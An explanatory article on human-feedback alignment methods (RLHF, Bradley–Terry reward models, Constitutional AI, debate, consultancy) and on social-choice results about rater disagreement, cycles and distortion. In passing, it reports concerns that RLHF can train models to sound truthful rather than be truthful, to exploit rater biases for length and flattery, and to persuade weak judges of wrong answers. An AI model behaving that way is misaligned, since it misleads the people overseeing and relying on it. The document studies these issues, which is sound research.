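# Human disagreement and the assumptions of alignment methods based on human feedback

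## Two ways of training AI on human judgement, and what each assumes

Developers first train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this early stage. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name and then went on to discuss the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

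To train a useful AI system, developers need a measure of which outputs are good. For some tasks a computer can supply one, by running code or checking a sum. For many others, such as writing a summary or giving advice, the measure has to come from people or a stand-in for them. Two families of methods train AI on such judgements. *Preference-based alignment* trains a model to produce the outputs that people, or a model of people's choices, prefer. *Debate* has two AI systems argue before a judge and rewards the one the judge picks. It belongs to *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot check unaided.

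People make mistakes, give different answers on different days and disagree with one another. Both families allow for only some of these, and which ones depends on the details of the procedure.

### Learning from comparisons

The best-known form of preference-based alignment is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward. But nobody can write down a formula for most of the things people want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. The contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair. They could also call a tie or mark the clips as incomparable, and the researchers left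 out the incomparable pairs. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a general-purpose language model, GPT-3, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by a team of about 40 contractors, then took three further steps.

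1. **Comparisons.** A rater, meaning a person who compares or scores AI outputs for training, reads a prompt and between four and nine answers to it, and ranks them. Each ranking yields a comparison for every pair: six from four answers, 36 from nine.
2. **Reward model.** The developers train a second model on these comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which predicts how much people will prefer that answer.
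3. **Training.** The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person takes part in this step. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model discourages answers unlike any the raters saw, where the reward model's scores mean little.

Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

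The second step turns choices into numbers, and for that it needs a theory of how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians proposed in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will choose A. A gap of 0 gives 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1, because only the gap matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

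To fit the reward model, the training algorithm adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters chose A over B, A's fitted score will be about 1 higher than B's. The formula also links separate comparisons. If A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A must score 2 higher than C, and about 88 of 100 raters should prefer A to C. No set of scores can fit a group in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

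The formula implies that a rater will almost never pick the worse of two very unequal clips, but people occasionally make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of choosing the better clip at 95%.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method still usually keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

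An AI model can also supply the comparisons or scores, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. This is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). *Constitutional AI* (2022), the paper that introduced it, used people to compare answers for helpfulness and a language model to compare them for harmlessness by answering multiple-choice questions. A set of rules written by people, the "constitution", guided the model's choices. RLAIF therefore still relies on human judgement, but concentrates it in the people who write the rules and in whatever the feedback model absorbed from its own training. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models.

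RLHF is now one of several training stages. In Lambert's account, developers first teach a model to follow instructions, then use RLHF and related methods for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, and then use automatically checkable rewards for subjects such as mathematics and code. Human comparisons are therefore used mostly where no program can determine who is right.

### Learning from arguments

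The methods so far rely on a rater, or a model in the rater's place, who can recognise the better answer on sight. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for tasks where raters cannot do this. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can judge others that they cannot perform, like the robot's backflip. In harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply. In a debate, the criticism continues until it reaches something a person can decide.

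In the basic protocol, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, play a zero-sum game. Each answers the same question, and then they take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing".

A small version of an example from the paper shows how this can work. The question is how many prime numbers there are up to 16, and the judge has no time to check every number. Alice says seven and Bob says six. Alice must now split her claim in two, so she says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half. Alice splits that into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the second count. She then claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob picks 15–16, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime and 16 is not. The judge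 checks only 15, finds that it is 3 times 5, and gives Bob the win.

The judge did some addition and tested one number. A range of a million would take about twenty splits. If Alice had given the correct answer, six, at the start, every split could also have been true, and Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

The training algorithm then uses the verdict as a reward, making the winner's behaviour more likely and the loser's less likely. One model can play both sides, so that it always faces an equally strong opponent. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most debates. Debate, too, can therefore depend on a learned imitation of people. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

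The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Arithmetic makes this true for counting primes, but whether it holds for ordinary questions is, they say, an empirical matter. Their everyday example is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange skips beaches and hotels to follow the one line of argument that both sides think decides the answer, and it stops at a point about passports that the judge can understand. But the preference for warmth came from the judge, and another judge might have preferred snow.

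### Consultancy, or one side of the argument

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) compares debate with a baseline called *consultancy*. A judge faces a question with two possible answers and talks to a single expert, who argues for one chosen at random and so defends the wrong answer half the time. The judge can question the expert before deciding. In this study, the questions were about a short story that the expert had read and the judge had not. The expert could write twice as much per round as a single debater, so that judges saw the same amount of argument in consultancy as in debate.

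Consultancy serves as a worst-case stand-in for RLHF. In both, someone who cannot check the facts hears from one source and has no good reason to trust it. Michael and colleagues argue that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful whether or not they are. *Confirmation bias* (2025) includes consultancy among the set-ups that could cause automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's advice.

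An RLHF-trained chatbot differs from a consultant in that it may be right far more than half the time, and nobody has instructed it to defend a falsehood. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that assigning the consultant's answer by a 50/50 draw probably makes consultancy easy to beat. They also tested *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, to see how well a system that already holds a wrong answer can persuade a weaker judge to accept it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses open consultancy as its main baseline and turns it into a debate by adding a critic who is free to agree or disagree. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) isolates the effect of rebuttal with double consultancy, in which the judge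 reads a case for each answer but neither consultant replies to the other. Some of these baselines are much harder to beat than others, so a reported win for debate over "consultancy" means little unless the reader knows which kind was used.

### Reliability, consistency and unanimity

Three properties of human judgement matter for both families. *Reliability* is how often judgements are correct when a correct answer exists. *Consistency* is whether one person gives the same judgement when asked the same question again, in the same or different words. *Unanimity* is whether different people who judge carefully would agree.

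Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. A rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds will prefer medical advice that recommends them, regardless of when the rater is asked or how the advice is worded. This rater is consistent but wrong, and if all the other raters share the belief, they will be unanimous too. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives another example, in which people judge a program written by an AI model but cannot tell from reading the code whether it will run.

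A rater who is mostly right can still be inconsistent. Someone who knows the subject but makes a random mistake one time in ten has a reliability of 90%. If asked the same two-option question twice, this person will give different answers 18% of the time.

The assumption of unanimity fails if one editor always prefers short explanations and another always prefers detailed ones. Each editor is consistent, but they disagree every time they compare a short explanation with a long one, and there may be no correct answer against which to measure the reliability of either.

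Two raters can disagree for different reasons. One of them may be wrong. They may have interpreted an ambiguous question differently. For example, a prompt that asks for "facts about Mercury" could mean the planet or the metal. Or they may both understand the question and know the same facts, but want different things. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what would end the disagreement. More time or better information should correct an error, and a clearer question should remove an ambiguity, but a difference in values can remain after both.

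The record of a comparison shows only that one person chose A and another chose B. Ambiguity is a persistent problem for RLHF because the person who rates an answer is often not the person who asked the question. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to infer what the user meant and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They acknowledged that a rater's guess could differ from the user's intention.

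How one classifies disagreements also depends on whether one thinks there is a right answer. For its problems on human error, AISI's agenda assumes that every output has a true quality that someone could in theory know, even if raters cannot see it yet. On that assumption, two careful raters who still disagree cannot both be right. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, instead describes human values as varying between individuals and cultures and changing over time. It treats distortions of judgement separately. For example, an irrelevant third option can shift someone's choice between two others, and a number someone has just seen can skew their estimate, an effect called anchoring.

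In May 2026 a partly overlapping team, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, named five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI:

- judgement that is biased and shifts with the context
- values that vary from person to person and are contested
- the limits on how long people can pay attention and how much they can get through
- difficulty in working out what would have happened otherwise, known as counterfactual reasoning
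- work that the supervisor does not know enough to check

Contested values threaten unanimity. The other four problems mainly threaten reliability, and judgement that shifts with the context also threatens consistency. More raters, or more hours from each, would help with the volume of work, but it is much less clear that they would help with the other problems.

### What the methods take for granted

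*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists two strong assumptions behind RLHF: that raters recognise good performance, and that reward models faithfully represent the raters' preferences. Read literally, the first is stronger than RLHF requires. As Lambert points out, the answer a rater chooses is often better than the alternatives shown without being correct in any absolute sense, and a model can learn from a comparison between two wrong answers.

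Raters also don't have to be right every time. Suppose each of them picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of 101 such raters will be right about 98% of the time, and a reward model with enough data will score the better answer higher. This calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent. A *systematic error* is a mistake that many people make in the same direction, so it does not cancel out. If each rater has a 60% chance of picking the worse answer, perhaps because it is longer, the majority of 101 raters will pick the worse answer about 98% of the time. Lambert lists both length and flattery among the things known to sway raters.

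RLHF also doesn't require everyone to agree. Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers, and don't claim that it captures human values in general. But the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score for the whole group and treats every choice of the lower-scored answer as chance. Seventy-three raters who firmly want A and 27 who firmly want B produce the same score gap of 1 as a hundred raters who each lean mildly towards A. The reward model therefore doesn't distinguish a divided group from a hesitant one, and how it combines the preferences of divided raters is a mathematical question.

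Debate is meant for supervising systems cleverer than the judge, who does not need to know the answer to the main question or even understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows nothing about an advanced branch of algebra but has to rule on one step of a proof thousands of pages long. The judge could still see that the step follows from three statements both debaters accept, without knowing what the terms mean. The researchers say they expect this example to leave readers uneasy.

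The judge may also answer inconsistently. Geoffrey Irving's later post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) models the *human oracle* as giving random answers. The oracle is an idealised source of answers to the small questions in which a debate ends. A procedure can overcome the randomness by asking the same question enough times. Systematic error is harder to overcome because the oracle will keep giving the same wrong answer, so the argument has to reach its conclusion through different questions. A separate body of proofs covers how much systematic error debate can tolerate.

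In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that above some threshold of judging ability, only the strength of the debaters should limit what debate can achieve. They left open whether people reach that threshold. They worried in particular about *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because one already likes its conclusion. One of the remedies they proposed was a majority vote of several judges, which helps with individual lapses but much less with a bias that the judges share.

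People who disagree about whether a government's economic policy worked can still agree on whether a particular figure appears in a report. Debate can use that agreement if checking the figure would settle the argument. If the argument is about whether lower inflation was worth the lost jobs, the result may depend on who is judging.

The table gives the assumptions in the weakest form that each method can work with.

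| | Preference-based alignment (Bradley–Terry form) | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliability** | Raters favour the better of two outputs more often than not, and their mistakes are random | The judge is right often enough on the small questions in which debates end |
| **Consistency** | A rater may change answers by chance, more often when the scores are close; wording and context do not push choices one way | The judge may waver from one asking to the next, but has few fixed errors for a debater to exploit |
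| **Unanimity** | One shared score per output describes the whole group of raters, and differences between them count as noise | People may divide on the main question, but careful judges would agree on the small ones that decide it |

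## Mathematical results on preference learning when raters disagree

Even when raters want different things, fitting the Bradley–Terry model produces a single set of scores for the whole group. Interpreting those scores is a problem in *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The theory grew out of the study of elections, and its results apply here if one treats raters as voters and answers as candidates.

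### What the scores measure in a divided group

Suppose a large group of raters compares answers to one prompt. Write p(A, B) for the share of comparisons between A and B that A wins, pooling everyone's choices. At the best-fitting scores, nudging any one of them up or down cannot make these choices more probable. For the Bradley–Terry formula, this condition works out, for every answer A, as

Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = Σ p(A, B)

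where both sums run over all the other answers B. The left side adds up the win rates that the scores predict for A, and the right side adds up A's actual win rates. The fitted scores may get particular match-ups wrong, but they get each answer's total right.

To derive the ranking, we add one half to both sides, as if A had also tied with itself. The left side is then the same function of the score for every answer, namely the sum of that score's predicted win rates against all the fitted scores. This function increases with the score, so an answer with a higher total of actual wins must have a higher score.

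The *Borda rule*, proposed by Jean-Charles de Borda in the 18th century, ranks election candidates in the same way. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, and the highest total wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on mixed preferences ranks answers as the Borda rule does. Their proof covers any *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation above to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

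The proof assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues relax the first assumption. If developers draw both answers independently from the same source, the scores rank answers by their average win rate against a random answer from that source, so comparisons with common answers count for more. Actual reward models have limited data and compute all their scores with the same parameters, so their rankings approximate the Borda ranking.

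*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the effect this can have. Five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

| | Wins against red | Wins against green | Wins against blue | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| **Blue** | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
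| **Green** | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five people put blue first, but red has the highest Borda score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these 15 choices gives green a score of 0, blue about 1.24 and red about 1.55. The reward model predicts that 58% of people will choose red over blue, but 60% choose blue.

Red leads only because green is also an option. If red and blue were the only options, blue would win by three to two. But everyone ranks green directly below red, as they might rank a clumsier wording of the same answer, so red gets five wins against green while blue gets only three. Voting theorists call options like red and green *clones*. They matter for language models because a model asked the same question many times tends to produce a few distinct answers in many wordings. Adding paraphrases of an answer that A beats easily will raise A's score, even though nobody's opinion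 has changed.

Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that Procaccia and colleagues published in 2025. It weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents, so twenty paraphrases together count about as much as one distinct answer. Developers have to decide what makes two answers similar. The guarantee also requires choice rates to change only gradually between similar answers, so it doesn't cover the colour example, where all five people choose red over green.

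Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a method should return blue, not red, when a majority puts blue first. But nobody ranks red last, and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours answers that are widely acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and others dislike. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. There is no mathematical way to settle which is better, but developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model have chosen the Borda side, whether or not they meant to.

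Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule also gives voters a reason to lie. If the three people who favour blue claim to rank red last, the scores become 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and blue wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preference. Here it would choose blue 60% of the time and red 40%.

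### Strength of preference

The colour example involves only the order of people's preferences. A second problem arises when some raters have stronger preferences than others. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B by 2 units on the Bradley–Terry scale, and 40% prefer B to A by 4 units. On average, B is better by 0.4 units (0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2).

A rater with a gap of 2 chooses the preferred answer 88.1% of the time, and a rater with a gap of 4 does so 98.2% of the time. The share of all choices that go to A is therefore

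0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.536

The reward model scores A about 0.14 higher to match a choice rate of 53.6%. This ranking is wrong, and more data won't correct it, because 53.6% is the true rate.

The minority's stronger preferences have little effect because a rater can't choose B more than 100% of the time. Doubling the gap from 2 to 4 raises the rate at which a rater chooses their preferred option by only ten percentage points. If all the preferences were ten times weaker, with gaps of 0.2 and 0.4, A would win about 49.0% of the comparisons and the reward model would correctly favour B. For small gaps, the choice rate rises almost in proportion to the gap, so how consistently raters choose an option shows how strongly they prefer it.

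Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from poorer families. A few users need the grant badly, but training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot not to mention it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model's ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent random draws from the same distribution for every answer. This condition fails for the Pell Grant because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about other content. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

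One remedy is to collect more data from each rater. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that two comparisons per rater, instead of one, can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a group, under mild conditions on its structure. The second comparison shows which preferences occur in the same person. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is.

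### Majorities and cycles

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Blue is the Condorcet winner among the five people above, since it beats both red and green by three to two. Some groups have no such winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of three people:

- Ana prefers red to blue and blue to green.
- Bob prefers green to red and red to blue.
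- Carla prefers blue to green and green to red.

Red beats blue by two to one, blue beats green by two to one, and green beats red by two to one. The group's choices form a *Condorcet cycle*, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show numerically why no set of scores can fit a cycle. To predict a two-thirds majority, the Bradley–Terry formula needs a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would total 2.08, but they must add up to zero because the cycle ends at the score where it began. The best the reward model can do is give all three colours the same score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that small accidents of training would probably leave one colour slightly ahead, and further training would then favour it for no good reason.

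In the simplest model of preferences, where every rater ranks the answers completely at random, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of answers grows. With three answers and three raters, it is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. Adding raters without limit raises it only to about 8.8%. With three raters and 300 answers, however, the answers can be divided into 100 separate sets of three, each with its own 5.6% chance of a cycle, and the probability that none of these sets contains one is about 0.3%. Dong and colleagues cite a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast, but they describe this as happening when the number of raters grows, rather than the number of answers.

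Modelling rankings as random assumes that raters have nothing in common. If most people tend to prefer better answers, cycles are rarer, and more raters make the majority's ranking clearer. Language models can produce any number of answers, but a cycle somewhere among 300 of them may involve only mediocre ones, and then it does little harm.

Dong and colleagues found that the reward model's design affects how much preference cycles matter. A reward model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with the same numbers get the same score. A longer list lets the model distinguish more answers, but it also exposes more cycles, which no score can fit. In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the model often fit best with a list of intermediate length.

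Dong and colleagues also report a more favourable result from Xiao and colleagues (2025). If a single rater judges each pair of answers, RLHF's ranking matches the majority's whenever the majority choices form a ranking, and it puts a Condorcet winner first. With one rater per pair, each recorded win rate is either 100% or zero, so an answer's Borda score is the number of rivals it beat, and an answer that beat all of them comes first. The same holds if several raters judge each pair and only the majority verdict goes into the training data, which Halpern and colleagues say is common practice. In the colour example, blue would then score 2, red 1 and green 0.

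With one rater per pair, though, the "majority" is one person. If 60% of people prefer blue to red, there is a 40% chance that the rater for that pair prefers red. The theorem guarantees that the reward model is consistent with the recorded choices, which may differ from those of the wider group.

### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by *axioms*, properties that a reasonable rule should always have. The colour example shows that RLHF can violate three of them. It can fail to select the majority's first choice, it can fail to select a Condorcet winner, and its choice between red and blue can depend on whether green is available.

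A weaker axiom, *Pareto optimality*, requires A to score higher than B if every rater prefers A to B. The Borda rule satisfies it. But the match between reward models and the Borda rule assumes that each answer can have any score, and in practice a model computes all its scores with the same parameters. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that Pareto optimality can fail when parameters are shared in this way. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain a counterexample with only two groups of raters in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*.

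Suppose the reward model must score each answer by a weighted sum of two numbers, x and y. The larger group of raters likes answers with a high total of x and y, and the smaller group likes answers with a low x. The larger group therefore ranks the three answers (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in that order, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse. The best fit follows the larger group's ranking and spaces the scores evenly, so the model uses x alone.

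Suppose each answer also has a near-copy, with the copy of the third at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to the original, because its total is 0.01 higher and its x is 0.01 lower. But the model still relies almost entirely on x, so it gives the copy a lower score. Fixing this would require more weight on y, which would worsen the model's fit to many larger disagreements.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this failure, which occurs with weighted sums, can also occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network of fixed width. They found a fix for weighted sums in an idealised case where the comparisons point equally often in every direction and the answers in each pair are equally far apart. Even then, the reward model may go against the majority. Ge and colleagues instead adapted a voting rule, which means giving up the usual way of training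 a reward model.

These results all show that a failure can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. Complete agreement is also rare among many raters, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. If a method violates the axiom there, an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could receive the higher score.

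### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Some methods avoid the single score, such as those that use a *maximal lottery*. A lottery assigns a probability to each answer, and we can compare two lotteries by drawing an answer from each and asking a random member of the group which is better. A lottery is maximal if it wins at least half the time against every other lottery.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it, so in the five-person example it returns blue. For Ana, Bob and Carla, it gives each colour a probability of one third. The probabilities are unequal when the majorities in the cycle differ in size. If red beats blue by 60 to 40, blue beats green by 70 to 30 and green beats red by 80 to 20, the lottery returns blue half the time, red a third of the time and green a sixth of the time.

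*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would choose. The language model then plays a game against an opponent, usually a version of itself, and wins when people would prefer its answer. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its own strategy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this approximates a maximal lottery. As in RLHF, a penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point.

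These methods also have drawbacks. Two users who ask the same question may get different answers purely by chance. Developers can no longer score an answer by itself, because the preference model can only compare it with another. Exact copies of an answer do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues warn that very close copies can change the lottery.

Nash learning also does not protect minorities in general. It randomizes among answers when majorities conflict, but it gives a probability of one to an answer that beats every other answer with 51% of the vote. In the example about strength of preference, A wins 53.6% of the comparisons, so the maximal lottery always returns A, even though B is better on average.

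### How much average utility can be lost

No method can always find the answer with the highest average utility, so researchers measure how far short a method can fall. *Distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a model could achieve to the average utility it does achieve. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility that was possible.

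Maximizing average utility is only one possible goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), on alignment with raters whose preferences vary, defends it with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Roughly, the theorem says that if individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent whenever all individuals are, then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Halpern and colleagues point out that this sum ignores how utility is distributed. An answer worth 2 to everyone counts the same as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest.

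Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the distortion of several methods. In their model, each person values every answer between 0 and 1, and chooses between two answers by a personal Bradley–Terry formula. A number β sets how closely choices follow values. They proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

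(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Nash learning achieves exactly this number. For RLHF with no limit on how far training can move the model, the worst case is at most the square of this number, and at least about β when β is large.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF, with no limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
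| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as raters become more decisive, because someone who always picks the preferred answer reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it. The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a simple case. Suppose β = 4 and 17% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 83% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Every comparison then comes out 50–50, so no method can use them to identify the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.17, about twice the 0.083 of the others.

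In practice, developers limit how far training can move the model. Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF can do much worse under such a limit, because its distortion can grow exponentially with β. Their proof uses three answers, a, b and c. With β = 10, suppose nearly everyone values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, while two people in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Almost every comparison in the data involves c, which nearly always wins, so the scores of a and b depend on how often each beats c. Because of those two people, b does so slightly more often. If the starting model almost never writes c, and training can't move it far enough to change that, RLHF is effectively choosing between a and b. It picks b, whose average utility is about 500 times lower.

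The example works because raters mostly compare answers with c, which the model hardly ever produces. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (ICML, a machine learning conference, 2026), addresses this question and shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper. It analyzes RLHF with *reward clipping*, which cuts off extreme scores before the language model trains on them. In what the paper calls a representative case, the distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B measures the mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model writes. When the two match, the distortion is at most a constant times β, so RLHF does as well as any method can, up to that constant.

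B grows slowly because it bounds the logarithm of a ratio. If some answer is 1,000 times more common in the comparisons than in the model's own output, B must be at least 6.9. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its lay summary that the loss is "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme."

The two papers' results are therefore mathematically consistent. Both allow for people who disagree and use personal Bradley–Terry choices, but the exponential result requires a large mismatch, while the favourable one requires a small mismatch and clipped scores. Developers are close to the favourable case if they ask raters to compare fresh answers from the model they are about to train, but may not be if they reuse old comparisons of other models' answers. Disagreement among raters is not enough to make RLHF fail badly, though even the best method can lose about half the possible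 utility when β is 4.

### Guarantees for separate groups

A result that is good on average can still be bad for some people. Many chatbots have some information about their users and can answer them differently. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used this to extend the guarantee to each of many groups at once.

Overlapping groups make separate training difficult, because a user who is both a parent and a coffee expert, for example, can get only one answer. Training separately for every combination of groups quickly becomes impractical, since ten groups can overlap in up to 1,024 ways. Brodkey and colleagues' method keeps one lottery for each group and answers a user with a blend of the lotteries for that user's groups. Each new comparison updates all the groups that the rater belongs to. With enough comparisons, the distortion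 in every group falls to the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for the population as a whole. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per rater in the training data, with the higher-rated coffee always winning, and measured the results on other people's ratings. The distortion in the worst-off of six overlapping groups averaged 1.08 for their method and 1.28 for Nash learning. Serving one of the four coffees uniformly at random gave 1.12. Nash learning raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several of the groups. These losses are far smaller than the worst cases in the theory, where distortion has no upper limit when raters always choose the answer they value more.

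Developers have to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. The groups also have to be informative. If parents disagree about coffee as much as everyone else does, knowing that a user is a parent doesn't improve the guarantee.

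## Mathematical results on debate when judges err or disagree

Preference-based alignment has to combine people's answers to the main question, whereas in debate the judge answers a much smaller question. Most of the theory of debate concerns how small that question can be and how reliably the judge has to answer it.

### Checking one disputed step

The theory of debate draws on *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful "prover" tries to convince a much weaker "verifier" that a claim is true. The verifier cannot redo the prover's work and has no reason to trust the prover, but can ask questions about the work.

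In the prime-counting debate, the judge had to test only one number because a wrong total must have at least one wrong part. Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to a long simulation. Alice states the result after half the steps and after all of them. If her final result is wrong, the mistake is in the first half or the second, and Bob says which. They then repeat this on the half he chose. Narrowing a billion steps to one takes about 30 rounds, and the judge checks only that step.

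Their 2018 theorem generalizes the idea by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a judge can solve the problems in a class called P. Given a proposed solution, it can also check answers to problems in the class NP, such as whether a completed sudoku obeys the rules. If the judge watches a debate whose number of rounds also grows polynomially, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. One such problem is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

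The judge in this theorem never makes a mistake. It always gives the same output for the same input, and that output counts as the truth. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

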